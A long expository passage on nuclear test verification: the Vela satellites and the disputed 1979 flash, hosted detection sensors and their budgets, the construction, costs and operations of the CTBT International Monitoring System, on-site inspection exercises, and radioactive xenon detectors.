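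The contract tied the spacecraft builder's fee to results. According to Axtell and Potter, the company could earn a fee of 14.9 percent for excellent performance and cost control, but only 1.55 percent for poor performance. It gained $25,000 for each spacecraft that passed a week-long test in a vacuum chamber and lost $20,000 for each that failed. Further payments depended on whether the satellites reached the right orbit and how long they lasted. Such terms suited spacecraft because both sides could measure success. They would have been harder to write for seismic research, where nobody knew in advance what a good result would look like.

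Axtell and Potter, both Air Force officers, also credited a small joint group of laboratory scientists and military staff. Some of its members designed the equipment, and the group could settle design questions without waiting for decisions from higher up. Few later verification projects had this arrangement, given how often researchers and users worked in separate departments.

The satellites lasted far longer than planned. The first six had a design life of six months, and the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems* records that even the least successful of them operated for ten times as long. Controllers switched off the last working satellite of the later, more advanced design in September 1984, more than 15 years after its launch. Some instruments did not last as long as the satellites. X-ray detectors on both satellites of the final pair, launched in April 1970, failed within two years.

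The programme also had unplanned benefits. In 1967 Vela satellites recorded a flash of gamma rays unlike that of any weapon, and in 1973 Los Alamos scientists published the discovery of gamma-ray bursts from deep space. Two Sandia employees developed a hot-air method of levelling solder for the satellites' circuits, and circuit-board manufacturers later adopted it. Sandia Lab News cites a 1989 estimate that the method saved industry about $250 million a year. If that estimate is even roughly right, the annual saving exceeded the total cost of the satellites in nominal terms. However, the saving came through the component market and created no private demand for test detection.

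### The disputed signal of September 1979

*VELA* (1993), a retrospective on the programme, reports that the satellites recorded about 40 events. The system also produced false alarms. In August 1972 an intense solar storm triggered it as if a bomb had exploded, but staff watching the data quickly recognized the cause.

On 22 September 1979, a satellite launched ten years earlier recorded a double flash near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica, and nobody could quickly settle what had caused it. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, and President Carter at first took the signal as evidence of a joint test. The White House then asked a panel of scientists to examine it. The panel's chairman, Jack Ruina, had directed ARPA while it was developing the first Vela satellites.

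In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The readings from the satellite's two bhangmeters did not match each other as they had for known explosions. A distant flash should affect both instruments in a fixed proportion, but a small object close to the satellite might reflect more sunlight into one than the other. The panel thought a tiny meteoroid could have struck the spacecraft and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight.

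Other instruments did not settle the question. The satellite's sensor for an explosion's radio pulse had already failed, and aircraft sent to sample the air found no radioactive debris. Critics suspected that the panel had reached a politically convenient answer, since a confirmed test would have forced the administration to act against Israel or South Africa. Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer re-examined the flash in 2017, and a year later they studied recordings of underwater sound and traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep. They concluded that a nuclear test was the much more likely explanation, and many specialists now agree, although no government has admitted to one.

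The sound and iodine are especially important evidence because a meteoroid striking a satellite could produce neither. The double flash recorded by one ageing satellite was strong evidence, since earlier signals of this kind had come from real explosions, but it left enough doubt for a government to avoid accusing anyone. A second type of sensor working at the time would have reduced that doubt considerably.

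### Sharing a satellite with another mission

The Air Force replaced its dedicated Vela satellites with sensors carried on satellites built for other missions. Engineers call such sensors hosted payloads. From the 1970s, Los Alamos and Sandia supplied detection sensors for the Defense Support Program, a series of satellites that give early warning of missile launches. The first sensors on a satellite of the military's Global Positioning System (GPS) went into orbit in April 1980.

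Hosting sensors on other satellites reduces what the verification budget has to cover. Vela's costs included the spacecraft and the rockets. With a hosted payload, NNSA pays for the sensors, while the Air Force, and now the Space Force, pays for a satellite that it would have launched anyway. Detection adds only the cost of the sensors, the work of fitting them to the host, and the ground stations that process their data. How much of the satellite's cost to charge to verification is an accounting choice, much as it was for the intelligence satellites that Cold War officials treated as free.

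The arrangement also made many more sensors affordable. About 30 GPS satellites are in operation, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Looking from space for nuclear detonations* notes that Cold War planners valued the large number because some detectors would remain if others failed. Having many sensors also helps locate an explosion. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a flash reaches one satellite a millisecond before another, the explosion was 300 kilometres closer to the first. Comparing arrival times at several satellites narrows the source to a small area. GPS satellites suit this task because they carry very accurate clocks and their positions are always known.

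Sharing a satellite makes the sensors dependent on their host. They have to fit the space, weight and power that the host's builders can spare, and they launch only when the host does. In March 2018, NNSA expected to launch its next high-orbit payload in 2019 on an Air Force research satellite (NNSA 2018), but the satellite did not launch until December 2021. The sensors also have to last as long as the host, because nobody can repair them in orbit. The design life of GPS satellites rose from 7.5 years in one generation to 12 in the next and 15 in the current one.

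Long schedules also make parts harder to obtain, because manufacturers may discontinue components that a programme still needs. Los Alamos takes about four and a half years to build, test and deliver one of its high-orbit SABRS payloads. By 2022 it could no longer plan more copies of the existing design, since many of the specialized components were no longer made. Its engineers had to start a new design with modern parts, and chose to divide the instruments into smaller units that a host satellite could accommodate more easily.

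### The Energy Department's budget, 1997 to 2026

In fiscal 1997, the first budget year after the CTBT opened for signature, satellites took most of the Energy Department's $69.6 million budget for test ban research, even though the new treaty was about underground tests. The National Research Council gives this breakdown of the budget.

| Research area | $ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
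| Satellite systems | 45.1 | 65% |
| Seismic methods | 11.6 | 17% |
| Automatic data processing | 6.5 | 9% |
| Radioactive particles and gases | 3.4 | 5% |
| Underwater sound | 1.2 | 2% |
| Low-frequency sound in air | 1.1 | 2% |
| Statistics | 0.6 | 1% |
| On-site inspection | 0.2 | 0.3% |

The satellite share was almost four times the seismic share, although the main technical doubt about the CTBT concerned small underground explosions, which these satellites cannot detect. The treaty's own monitoring network does not include satellites. The satellite share was large partly because flight hardware is expensive and needs regular replacement. The military would also have wanted the sensors without a treaty. HigherGov's *NUDET Detection System*, an entry in a commercial database of Pentagon budgets, lists attack warning and the management of US nuclear forces among their purposes, alongside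 treaty monitoring. According to the entry, a US law requires the government to keep its detection capability at or above its 2008 level. No comparable military need supported on-site inspection research, which received $0.2 million.

This military demand has kept the programme stable. For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting the wider nonproliferation account by 5 percent, from $2.396 billion to $2.285 billion, but the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025) still listed delivering satellite payloads among its priorities. Congress approved $2.367 billion, according to the next year's edition. The department's *Laboratory Table* (2026) shows that funding for detonation detection at Lawrence Livermore, one of the participating weapons laboratories, was $29.3 million in both 2025 and 2026.

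The Pentagon's separate procurement line for the detection system is much smaller. It ranged from $4.4 million to $9.2 million a year between 2016 and 2023 and has been zero since. But the Pentagon still pays for the host satellites, and another HigherGov entry describes a major upgrade of the ground system to handle data from the next GPS series.

The last of eight detectors in the current GPS series reached orbit in May 2025. Sandia National Laboratories' *Space-based nuclear detonation detection mission endures* gives 2027 as the launch date for the first of the next series, which the two laboratories spent 12 years designing and qualifying. Its new optical sensor takes tens of thousands of images a second, which should help distinguish real explosions from false signals. Vela went from first studies to orbit in four years, with simpler sensors and a design life of six months.

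### Imaging satellites came from intelligence

Photographic satellites, by contrast, began as intelligence tools and were later used for arms control. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force developed the first of them, CORONA, to find out how many missiles the Soviet Union had. CORONA dropped its film in capsules with parachutes, which aircraft caught in mid-air. After a series of failures, it returned its first pictures in 1960 and helped show that the Soviet missile force was smaller than Americans had feared.

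Negotiators based the superpowers' 1972 missile limits on what these cameras could photograph; no treaty requirement had shaped the cameras' design. They counted launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, because these were large, fixed or slow to build, and visible from above, as large data centres are today. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

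Secrecy limited how governments could use the results. Another version of *Satellite Systems* reports that officials made the reconnaissance and early-warning programmes secret in 1962, and that the early-warning satellites' mission stayed classified until after the Gulf War of 1991. A government that showed a photograph to support an accusation risked revealing how good its cameras were. The pictures also could not show what was inside a missile, so negotiators needed inspectors on the ground once they wanted to limit the warheads themselves.

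## Building the International Monitoring System of the test ban treaty

The CTBT relies on the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of stations whose data every signatory can obtain. Shared data matters because the treaty is open to every country, and secret satellite photographs are poor evidence when most members cannot examine them. Seismologists from national programmes, including the American and Norwegian ones, spent twenty years designing and testing the core of the network before governments agreed to pay for it together.

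### Three trial exchanges

The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, after a proposal by Sweden. The group had to work out how countries could pool their seismic data to detect and locate underground explosions. Console notes in *The GSE Story* that the group's first mandate also covered the financial implications of the data centres such a system would need.

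The group met once or twice a year until 1996, and more than 50 countries took part. Every report and technical format needed unanimous agreement, so a single delegation could block a decision. The advantage was that many governments' own experts had already approved the procedures when treaty negotiations began. National institutions supplied the equipment and the people, some of whom stayed for decades. Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years and directed NORSAR for most of that time.

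North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* describes the three trials in which the Group of Scientific Experts tested its ideas. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged only measurements that their analysts had taken from recordings, such as the arrival times of waves. They sent these over the telex network that weather services used. The group reported that most procedures worked but some needed further development. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the recordings themselves, and a year later the group agreed to try this on a large scale.

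The second trial ran for six weeks in 1991. Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed recordings from around the world. Email worked better than telex. The four centres produced different lists of events that were very hard to reconcile, so the experts concluded that one centre would be preferable.

The third trial was based at the centre in Arlington, where the United States was already paying for a prototype from its seismic research budget. The end of the Cold War had removed old objections to sending continuous recordings in real time. In May 1993 two analysts in Arlington worked two days a week on events in northern Europe. By January 1995 a team of nine to twelve covered the whole world every day, using continuous data from more than 50 stations, and published its list of events within 48 hours. Software drafted each list. Analysts rejected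 about half of the events it proposed and added events it had missed, which made up about a tenth of the final list. In one experiment two teams analysed the same data separately, and their lists differed mainly on the weakest detectable events.

When the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, the seismic part of its monitoring system had been running at full scale for more than 20 months. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies, largely because of the group's work. The prototype centre did not begin processing data on low-frequency sound in the air, another of the four, until 1998.

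In its final year, the Group of Scientific Experts asked governments to keep the prototype running while they built the permanent system. They did so until 20 February 2000, when a new data centre in Vienna took over. By then the Arlington centre had catalogued 99,212 events in five years and had produced a list for all but seven days, which were missed after a database failure. The transfer of its software continued into 2002. The handover was more orderly than the closure of the Montana array, and the new organization began with software that had already processed five years of real data.

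### The planned network

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, a total of 337 facilities in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how many stations the organization had certified as meeting its technical specifications by the end of 2025.

| Station type | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground vibrations, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
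| Auxiliary seismic | Ground vibrations, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Total | | 321 | 293 |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor all the oceans because a layer of seawater about a kilometre down carries sound very efficiently. Each infrasound station measures tiny changes in air pressure with four to 15 instruments, often spread over several square kilometres. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive material, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

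Governments originally expected to prepare the verification system in three years, according to *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015). The first stations began reporting to Vienna in 2000, and less than half of the network was in place by late 2006. By April 2015, about 85 percent of the 337 facilities were certified. Progress then slowed sharply. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) lists 292 certified stations in June 2025, only three more than in 2022. An infrasound station in China was the only addition that year.

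Of the 28 stations still uncertified at the end of 2025, eight had been built, two were under construction, five were in contract talks, and work on 13 had not begun. Host governments can delay a station for years, and CTBTO credits political agreements for recent progress in several countries where work had stalled. In March 2026 CTBTO signed an agreement with Côte d'Ivoire on the stations there, and in April it announced that an infrasound station in Antarctica had brought the United States close to completing its share. In July it said the whole network was still just over 90 percent complete.

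### From a station to a government

When a country sets off a nuclear explosion underground, the first seismic waves reach nearby stations within seconds and distant ones within tens of minutes. A computer at each station authenticates the data, so recipients can tell whether anyone has altered them, and sends them to Vienna over a closed network of satellite, internet and land links. The network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025.

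At the International Data Centre in Vienna, software picks out signals at individual stations, then looks for signals at several stations that could have come from the same place at the same time. In 2025 experts from the member states approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA for this second step. The program works out the set of events that best explains all the signals. Analysts check the results, correct wrong matches and add events that the software missed. They review 100 to 300 events on an ordinary day and more than 1,000 on the busiest. The centre then screens out events that are clearly natural, such as those deeper than anyone can drill.

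Within hours of a suspicious event, governments receive its time, location, depth and magnitude, along with the raw recordings. Evidence from radioactive material may follow days or weeks later. About 2,000 people in 153 countries had access to the data in mid-2025, but 34 signatories had no access. Many governments lack specialists who can interpret the data, so the CTBTO trains them and helps to set up national data centres, most recently in Somalia and Latvia.

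As under earlier treaties, governments judge whether anyone has broken the rules, and the Vienna centre does not even decide whether an explosion was nuclear. This keeps the technical staff out of political disputes, but it also means that 188 governments could reach different conclusions from the same recordings.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only country to have tested nuclear weapons this century, and the network detected all six of its announced tests. CTBTO's results show that the data centre located the last test more precisely than the first.

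| | 9 October 2006 | 3 September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Body-wave magnitude (mb) | 4.08 | 6.07 |
| Stations that contributed | 22 | 189 |
| Area likely to contain the explosion | 880 km² | 109 km² |

The growth of the network explains only part of this improvement. The 2017 explosion was two units of magnitude larger, so its waves were about 100 times as large and far more stations would have detected it even if the network had not grown. The 2006 result is in some ways more impressive, because the network had less than half of its stations in place and still located an explosion of less than a kiloton to within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area that the treaty allows inspectors to search.

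Floyd (2026), in *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future*, writes that the system can now detect explosions as small as 500 tonnes of TNT. That is half the size of the smallest test American officials thought they could detect in granite in 1963. Floyd heads the CTBTO, which runs the system, and so has a reason to present it favorably, but its record of detecting North Korea's tests makes the figure plausible. However, North Korea announced its tests, and after 2006 monitors knew where to look. If the Berkner panel's estimate is right, a state could make a five-kiloton explosion look like a 500-tonne one by testing in a cavity.

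Other instruments also recorded the North Korean tests, and large powers do not depend on the IMS. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos, told Oleson that the United States would always look first to its own sensors and intelligence, which are more sensitive in the regions it cares about. Randy Bell, who then ran the Vienna data centre, valued the network for data that all sides trust and for its reach. The United States hosts only about a tenth of the stations but receives data from all of them. Most other signatories could not afford a global network of their own.

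### An organization without a treaty in force

The treaty will take effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states has ratified it. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but ratifications were missing from nine of the 44, including China, Russia and the United States. The treaty requires its verification system to be ready on the day it takes effect, so the signatories created a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build the system in advance. The commission's secretariat began work in Vienna the following March. People usually use "CTBTO" to mean this commission and its staff, but the permanent organization of that name will exist only when the treaty is in force.

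All signatories, including those that have not ratified the treaty, belong to the commission and owe contributions to its budget. The commission sets each country's share using the United Nations scale, which depends mainly on national income, so rich countries pay most of the budget regardless of how many stations they host. Countries pay part of their share in dollars and part in euros, which protects the commission from swings in the exchange rate.

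The commission operates the network provisionally, but the stations and data centre run much as they would if the treaty were in force. The missing legal basis causes smaller problems. The commission wants an agreement with each host country that exempts its equipment from taxes and customs duties, but only 50 of the 89 hosts have signed one, and 42 of these agreements are in force. In 2025 it sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries, and a customs delay can keep a broken station out of service.

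### What the system has cost

CTBTO's budgets from 1997 to 2025 total $3,145.76 million, an average of about $108 million a year. The 2025 budget was $139.31 million, and the secretariat had 340 staff that July.

Installing and upgrading stations accounted for $557.57 million of the total, or about $1.7 million for each of the 321 planned stations. The whole system has cost about 5.6 times as much, so a government that had budgeted only for building the stations would have missed more than four fifths of the cost. Administration explains only part of the difference. About 80 percent of the total went to verification, including nearly $2 billion for operating and repairing the stations, moving and analysing their data, and preparing for inspections. The 5.6 ratio reflects 29 years of operation and would have been lower after ten.

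Staffing follows the same pattern. Of the 325 employees on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025, 103 worked at the data centre, 78 on the stations and 33 on inspections. Another 107 worked in administration, law, external relations and similar areas.

The totals are approximate. They are in nominal dollars and combine $1,772.95 million with €1,175.13 million, converted at the July 2025 exchange rate. At one dollar to the euro, the rate CTBTO used for its 2025 budget, the total would be about $2,948 million. Actual spending can also differ from the budget. In 2025 it was $157.96 million, including money left over from earlier years.

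More importantly, the totals exclude much of what governments pay directly:

- Host countries pay to operate and maintain the auxiliary seismic stations, which make up more than a third of the network.
- Countries fund their own national data centres and the experts who use the data.
- Some governments donate money, equipment or software. The United States has supplied software for analysing seismic data, and NORSAR has contributed a tool that estimates the smallest event the network could detect.
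- National research budgets paid for the three trials and for the decades of seismology before them.

Nobody has published a full total, so $3.1 billion is a minimum. It is still modest next to national spending. In 2015 the CTBTO's budget was about $126 million, while the US NNSA's nonproliferation research office had $393 million.

Private companies receive much of this money as suppliers, as in the American programmes. The CTBTO committed $96 million to purchases in 2025, and manufacturers service some of the equipment they have sold.

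### Late payments and old equipment

Many governments paid late in 2025. By the end of the year, the CTBTO had collected 84.3 percent of the dollar contributions due and 83.5 percent of the euro contributions, compared with 95.4 and 93.4 percent a year earlier. Only 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full. If the contributions due matched the budget, about $13 million and €9.5 million were unpaid.

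The commission also froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 figure, which is a cut after inflation. Governments softened the effect by giving up $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023 that they could have taken back. Most of the money they gave up was for maintaining stations.

The freeze comes at a bad time because many stations are old. CTBTO has postponed replacing major equipment by running it beyond its planned life, but says this cannot continue. In 2025 it worked on 62 replacement projects, finished 13 of them, and certified only one new station. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. A hydroacoustic station on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, needed a ship to repair its undersea cable. Engineers are developing cable connectors that would let crews replace one section without disturbing the rest.

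In 2024, data availability, the share of expected data that arrives, was 97.5 percent for certified infrasound stations and 87.8 percent for primary seismic stations, but only 84.1 percent for auxiliary seismic stations. The treaty makes host countries responsible for maintaining auxiliary stations, and some developing countries cannot manage it. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have paid for repairs, and two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan returned to service in 2025. Charging the hosts kept these costs out of the common budget but left over a third of the network dependent on whether each host could pay.

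### Rehearsing on-site inspections

Seismic data can show that an explosion took place, but not always that it was nuclear. The treaty's final check is an on-site inspection, in which a team searches the area for physical evidence. A member state has to request the inspection, and the Executive Council of the treaty organization has to approve it (CTBTO, 2025). The council will not exist until the treaty is in force, so until then the organization can only rehearse inspections.

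The treaty's Preparatory Commission trains volunteers as stand-in inspectors and had about 240 on its list in 2025. They practise techniques such as flying over a site, listening for aftershocks, measuring gamma radiation and mapping the ground's electrical conductivity to find cavities. In late 2025, experts from seven countries tested several of these methods around a cave system in Slovakia. China gave technical support for one of them, a seismic survey using distributed acoustic sensing, which measures vibrations along an optical fibre.

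Full-scale rehearsals are rare. The CTBTO held the first in Kazakhstan in 2008 and the second in Jordan in 2014. It planned the third for Sri Lanka in 2025, but Sri Lanka withdrew that February and Namibia replaced it. According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), the exercise began on 10 October 2026 and was due to end on 20 November. It had a base in the town of Swakopmund and involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment.

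The teams had to search about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organizers had prepared. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, puts the cost of the exercise at 150 million Namibian dollars, less than a tenth of CTBTO's annual budget. The scenario was fictional, and the organizers generated the data artificially, without nuclear material. But inspectors faced the realistic difficulty of working against a radioactive background. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) reports that the area included uranium mines and soil naturally rich in uranium.

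Such an exercise can expose faulty equipment, poor procedures and transport problems. It cannot show whether the council would approve an inspection of a powerful state. Nor can it show how a government with something to hide would treat the inspectors, since Namibia had invited them. The inspectors' operating manual is still a draft, almost thirty years after the commission began its work.

### Tsunami warnings and research

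At first many governments wanted the data used only for monitoring nuclear tests. They changed their minds after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people. IMS stations had recorded the earthquake, but there was no arrangement for passing their data to tsunami warning centres. The CTBTO now has agreements to supply data to these centres in 22 countries, including Cuba and Peru, which joined in 2025.

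The monitoring system has since had other uses. In 2011, seismic and hydroacoustic stations recorded the earthquake off Japan, infrasound stations picked up an explosion at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and radionuclide stations tracked the fallout around the world. In 2017, two hydroacoustic stations recorded a sound from near the last known position of the missing Argentine submarine *San Juan*, about 6,000 and 7,700 kilometres away. Searchers found the wreck a year later, less than 20 kilometres from the position calculated from those recordings. Biologists have also used the hydrophones to identify a previously unknown population of pygmy blue whales.

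These benefits help to justify the budget, particularly to countries that do not worry much about nuclear tests, but they have not brought the network any paying customers. Researchers receive data free under contracts with CTBTO, which covered only 60 users in 13 countries at the end of 2025. The organization gains from the methods these researchers develop. For example, a whale researcher who finds a better way to separate faint calls from ocean noise also gives the data centre a way to look for weaker explosions.

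## Detecting radioactive xenon: national designs for one network

Radioactive material can show whether an underground explosion was nuclear when seismic recordings cannot, but a well-sealed test traps nearly all of it in the rock. The main exception is xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing. It can seep to the surface through cracks and travel thousands of kilometres on the wind. Xenon detectors are called noble gas systems, after xenon's chemical family. State laboratories in four countries developed them separately, all for the CTBT's monitoring network.

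In *Ten Years of Development of Equipment for Measurement of Atmospheric Radioactive Xenon*, Auer, Kumberg and colleagues call xenon detections the most convincing evidence that North Korea's 2006 explosion was nuclear. Other gases are less useful. An explosion produces about a twentieth as much krypton-85 as xenon-133, and the air already contains a lot of krypton-85 from other sources. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons hit calcium in the surrounding rock, is a good tracer for inspectors at a suspected test site but is too hard to measure continuously at remote stations.

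Xenon does not always escape in detectable amounts. The Arms Control Association's *Japan's Special $2.43 million USD Contribution to the CTBTO* reports that the network could not confirm any radioactive material from North Korea's two tests in 2016. A state may therefore have conducted a test even if the network detects no xenon, although a detection can support an accusation.

### From an air sample to a suspect

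Xenon makes up less than one ten-millionth of the atmosphere. The network's minimum sample, 10 cubic metres of air, contains less than one cubic centimetre of xenon, almost all of it stable. A noble gas system pumps air through activated charcoal, which holds xenon more strongly than it holds oxygen or nitrogen. Heating the charcoal to between 250 and 300°C releases the xenon into a stream of helium or nitrogen. Further traps remove water, carbon dioxide and radon. Removing radon matters most because it is radioactive, and ordinary air contains about 10,000 times more radon activity than the lowest level of xenon-133 that a station must be able to detect.

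That level is one millibecquerel per cubic metre, which means about 650 atoms of xenon-133 in each cubic metre of air, with one decaying every 17 minutes. Auer and colleagues explain the choice with a rough calculation. A one-kiloton underground test might release 10^14 becquerels of xenon-133. The air would dilute the gas by a factor of between 10^14 and 10^18 over the roughly 1,000 kilometres to the nearest station. The station would then measure between 0.1 and 1,000 millibecquerels per cubic metre, so the network would probably detect the test but could miss it in unfavourable weather.

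The system next counts the decays. The French design uses a germanium crystal that measures the energy of gamma rays precisely. The original American and Swedish designs hold the gas in a small plastic cell that detects electrons, surrounded by a second detector for gamma rays and X-rays. Xenon often emits an electron and a ray together, so counting only simultaneous hits excludes most stray radiation. The plastic absorbs about 5 percent of the xenon and releases some of it during later measurements, so operators have to measure the empty cell before each sample and subtract the result.

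Some xenon is lost before it reaches the detector, so the system also measures how much stable xenon arrives. Each cubic metre of air contains 0.087 cubic centimetres of xenon. If the detector holds 1.2 cubic centimetres, the sample represents 1.2 ÷ 0.087, or about 14 cubic metres of air. An activity of 14 millibecquerels would then mean a concentration of about one millibecquerel per cubic metre.

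Four radioactive forms of xenon are relevant, and they decay at very different rates. The fraction left after a time t is (1/2)^(t/T), where T is the half-life. Ten days is 1.9 half-lives for xenon-133, which leaves 27 percent, and 26 half-lives for xenon-135, which leaves about one atom in 80 million.

| Form of xenon | Half-life | Left after 2 days | Left after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 89% | 56% |
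| Xenon-133 | 5.24 days | 77% | 27% |
| Xenon-133m | 2.19 days | 53% | 4% |
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | 2.6% | 0.000001% |

These figures, which leave out any new xenon that forms as other radioactive debris decays, show why speed matters. An explosion creates its xenon all at once, while fuel in a power reactor accumulates the longer-lived forms over months. A high ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 therefore points towards a bomb, but the evidence is gone within days. The CTBTO detected radioactive noble gases at Takasaki, Japan, in April 2013, seven weeks after North Korea's third test, when less than 0.2 percent of the original xenon-133 remained.

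Finally, analysts run weather models backwards to find where the air came from. Readings without xenon also help, because they rule out places from which the wind would have carried gas to the station. For the 2013 case, *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* combined 57 readings from four stations. The result is a region rather than a point, so analysts compare it with the location from seismic stations.

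### Four laboratories and a shared trial

Before the treaty, measuring radioactive xenon was skilled manual work. Since 1980, staff on the Schauinsland, a mountain in Germany's Black Forest, had collected xenon for a week at a time on charcoal cooled with liquid nitrogen, then analysed it at a laboratory in Freiburg. The CTBT network had to produce a result every day from remote sites with no specialists, measure all four forms separately, and report within 48 hours.

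No company offered automated equipment for detecting radioactive xenon in the mid-1990s. Within a few years, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, the Swedish defence research agency FOI, the French atomic energy commission CEA and Russia's Khlopin Radium Institute had each developed a system. Each was backed by a state that already wanted to know about other countries' nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gave all four a common specification.

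In 1999 the treaty's Preparatory Commission ordered a comparison that became the International Noble Gas Experiment. According to *Next Generation Noble Gas Systems Acceptance Process* (Plenteda and Kalinowski, 2018), the experiment's main questions were whether noble gas monitoring was reliable, whether equipment could meet the minimum requirements, and whether it could work under real station conditions.

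The German radiation protection office ran the four systems side by side in Freiburg until February 2001. Its staff injected known amounts of radioactive xenon and re-analysed some samples in their own laboratory. All four were sensitive enough and measured activity to within about 10 to 20 percent. This agreement also had political value, because governments that distrusted each other could see that their own laboratory's equipment produced much the same results as everyone else's.

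In 2000, during the trial, the instruments in Freiburg recorded a xenon-135 to xenon-133 ratio of nearly 10 in ordinary air, probably from a power reactor starting up. This disproved specialists' long-held belief that such a high ratio could come only from an explosion. Auer and colleagues concluded that analysts need to measure more than two xenon isotopes and consider the station's history before they can attribute a signal to a test.

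The systems proved harder to run in the field than in the laboratory comparison. The rules allow each system at most 15 days out of service a year. Between July 2004 and July 2008, the systems were out of service 26 percent of the time, or about 95 days a year. The French system on the Schauinsland stopped for ten months after its detector's cooling failed, and it later stood idle while staff waited for compressor parts. Local operators could often fix software and gas-handling faults within days if they had spares, but detector failures took weeks or months.

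Reliability has improved since then but is still below the required 95 percent. In 2024, certified noble gas systems delivered 87.3 percent of the expected data, according to CTBTO. The simpler samplers for radioactive particles reached 95.5 percent. Using several designs probably makes the noble gas systems harder to keep running, since each design has its own spare parts, training and data formats.

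### Small manufacturers and their customers

After the Freiburg trial, two of the laboratories passed their designs to companies. The Swedish firm Gammadata took on FOI's system, which companies in the Scienta group now make. Environnement S.A. produced the French one. Scienta SAUNA Systems' *Solutions for Automated Radionuclide Xenon Detection* dates the first commercial Swedish system to 2004. The Khlopin institute continued to supply its own design. The first American system never became a commercial product, though other designs used its counting method.

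| Country | State developer | First system | In the network, late 2018 | Newer system and its maker or developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | FOI | SAUNA | 17 | SAUNA III (Scienta) |
| France | CEA | SPALAX | 10 | SPALAX-NG (CEA) |
| Russia | Khlopin Radium Institute | ARIX | 4 | MIKS (VNIIA, another state institute) |
| United States | Pacific Northwest | ARSA | 0 | Xenon International (Teledyne Brown Engineering) |

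Sales are small even for the leading supplier. In *Next generation of SAUNA systems* (2018), Berglund counted 37 of the Swedish company's systems in operation worldwide, fewer than three for each year since the first sale. About 20 must have been outside the treaty network, with customers in places including South Korea, China, the Middle East and the United States. National monitoring programmes thus roughly doubled the company's market, but it did not become an ordinary commercial one, since most of these buyers were presumably governments or institutes working for them.

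Published figures set only rough limits on the price of a xenon detection system. In 2017 Japan gave the CTBTO $2.43 million for work that included a mobile noble gas system, its deployment, background measurements and software, according to the CTBTO's *Japan gives US$ 2.43 Million to boost nuclear test detection*. One system must therefore have cost well under that amount.

The US Air Force bought ARCS, a related American design, under a contract with a ceiling of $40 million (Teledyne Brown Engineering, 2020). HigherGov's *Indefinite Delivery Contract FA702220D0003* shows $24.5 million committed by November 2025, while Federal Compass' *FA702220D0003* gives $28.6 million. The contract covers several systems and their spares, so dividing either sum by the number of systems would not give a reliable unit price. The government awarded the contract without competition because it believed only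 one company could do the work.

Development costs are even harder to find, because they are included in the budgets of state laboratories. The US Energy Department's 1997 budget, for example, did not list spending on gas detection separately from particle detection. One clear figure comes from Sweden, where *SAUNA Cube*, published by the innovation agency Vinnova, records a grant of 2 million kronor (a little over $200,000) towards a prototype of a smaller and cheaper system between 2017 and 2019. FOI developed the resulting product, SAUNA QUBE, which governments can place in dense groups. Each unit is less sensitive than a full system, but several together can locate a source better. Public money was still supporting new designs even though there was already an established manufacturer with paying customers.

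### A network that has almost stopped growing

The treaty network is due to have noble gas systems at 40 of its 80 radionuclide stations. By June 2025, nearly 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, 32 were installed and 26 were certified, and CTBTO gives the same figures for the end of the year. At the end of 2018 the figures were 31 and 25, so each rose by one in seven years. Only five of the network's 16 laboratories were certified for noble gas work. The first conference of member states after the treaty takes effect will decide whether to equip the other 40 stations.

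Much of the effort has gone into replacing old equipment. CTBTO installed five newer-generation systems in 2025, but most appear to have replaced existing ones, since the total number of systems hardly changed. Fourteen of that year's 62 replacement projects involved noble gas systems.

The newer systems take larger samples in less time. SAUNA III collects xenon for six hours instead of twelve and can detect xenon-133 at 0.15 millibecquerels per cubic metre, compared with 0.25 before. Its detection limit for the short-lived xenon-135 is less than half what it was. Shorter samples let analysts determine more precisely when the gas arrived, which narrows the area the wind could have brought it from. The system uses nitrogen instead of helium, which lowers running costs, and operators can upgrade an existing SAUNA II rather than buy a new unit. SAUNA III was the first of the new generation to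 enter certified operation, at stations in Brazil, Japan, Norway and Sweden.

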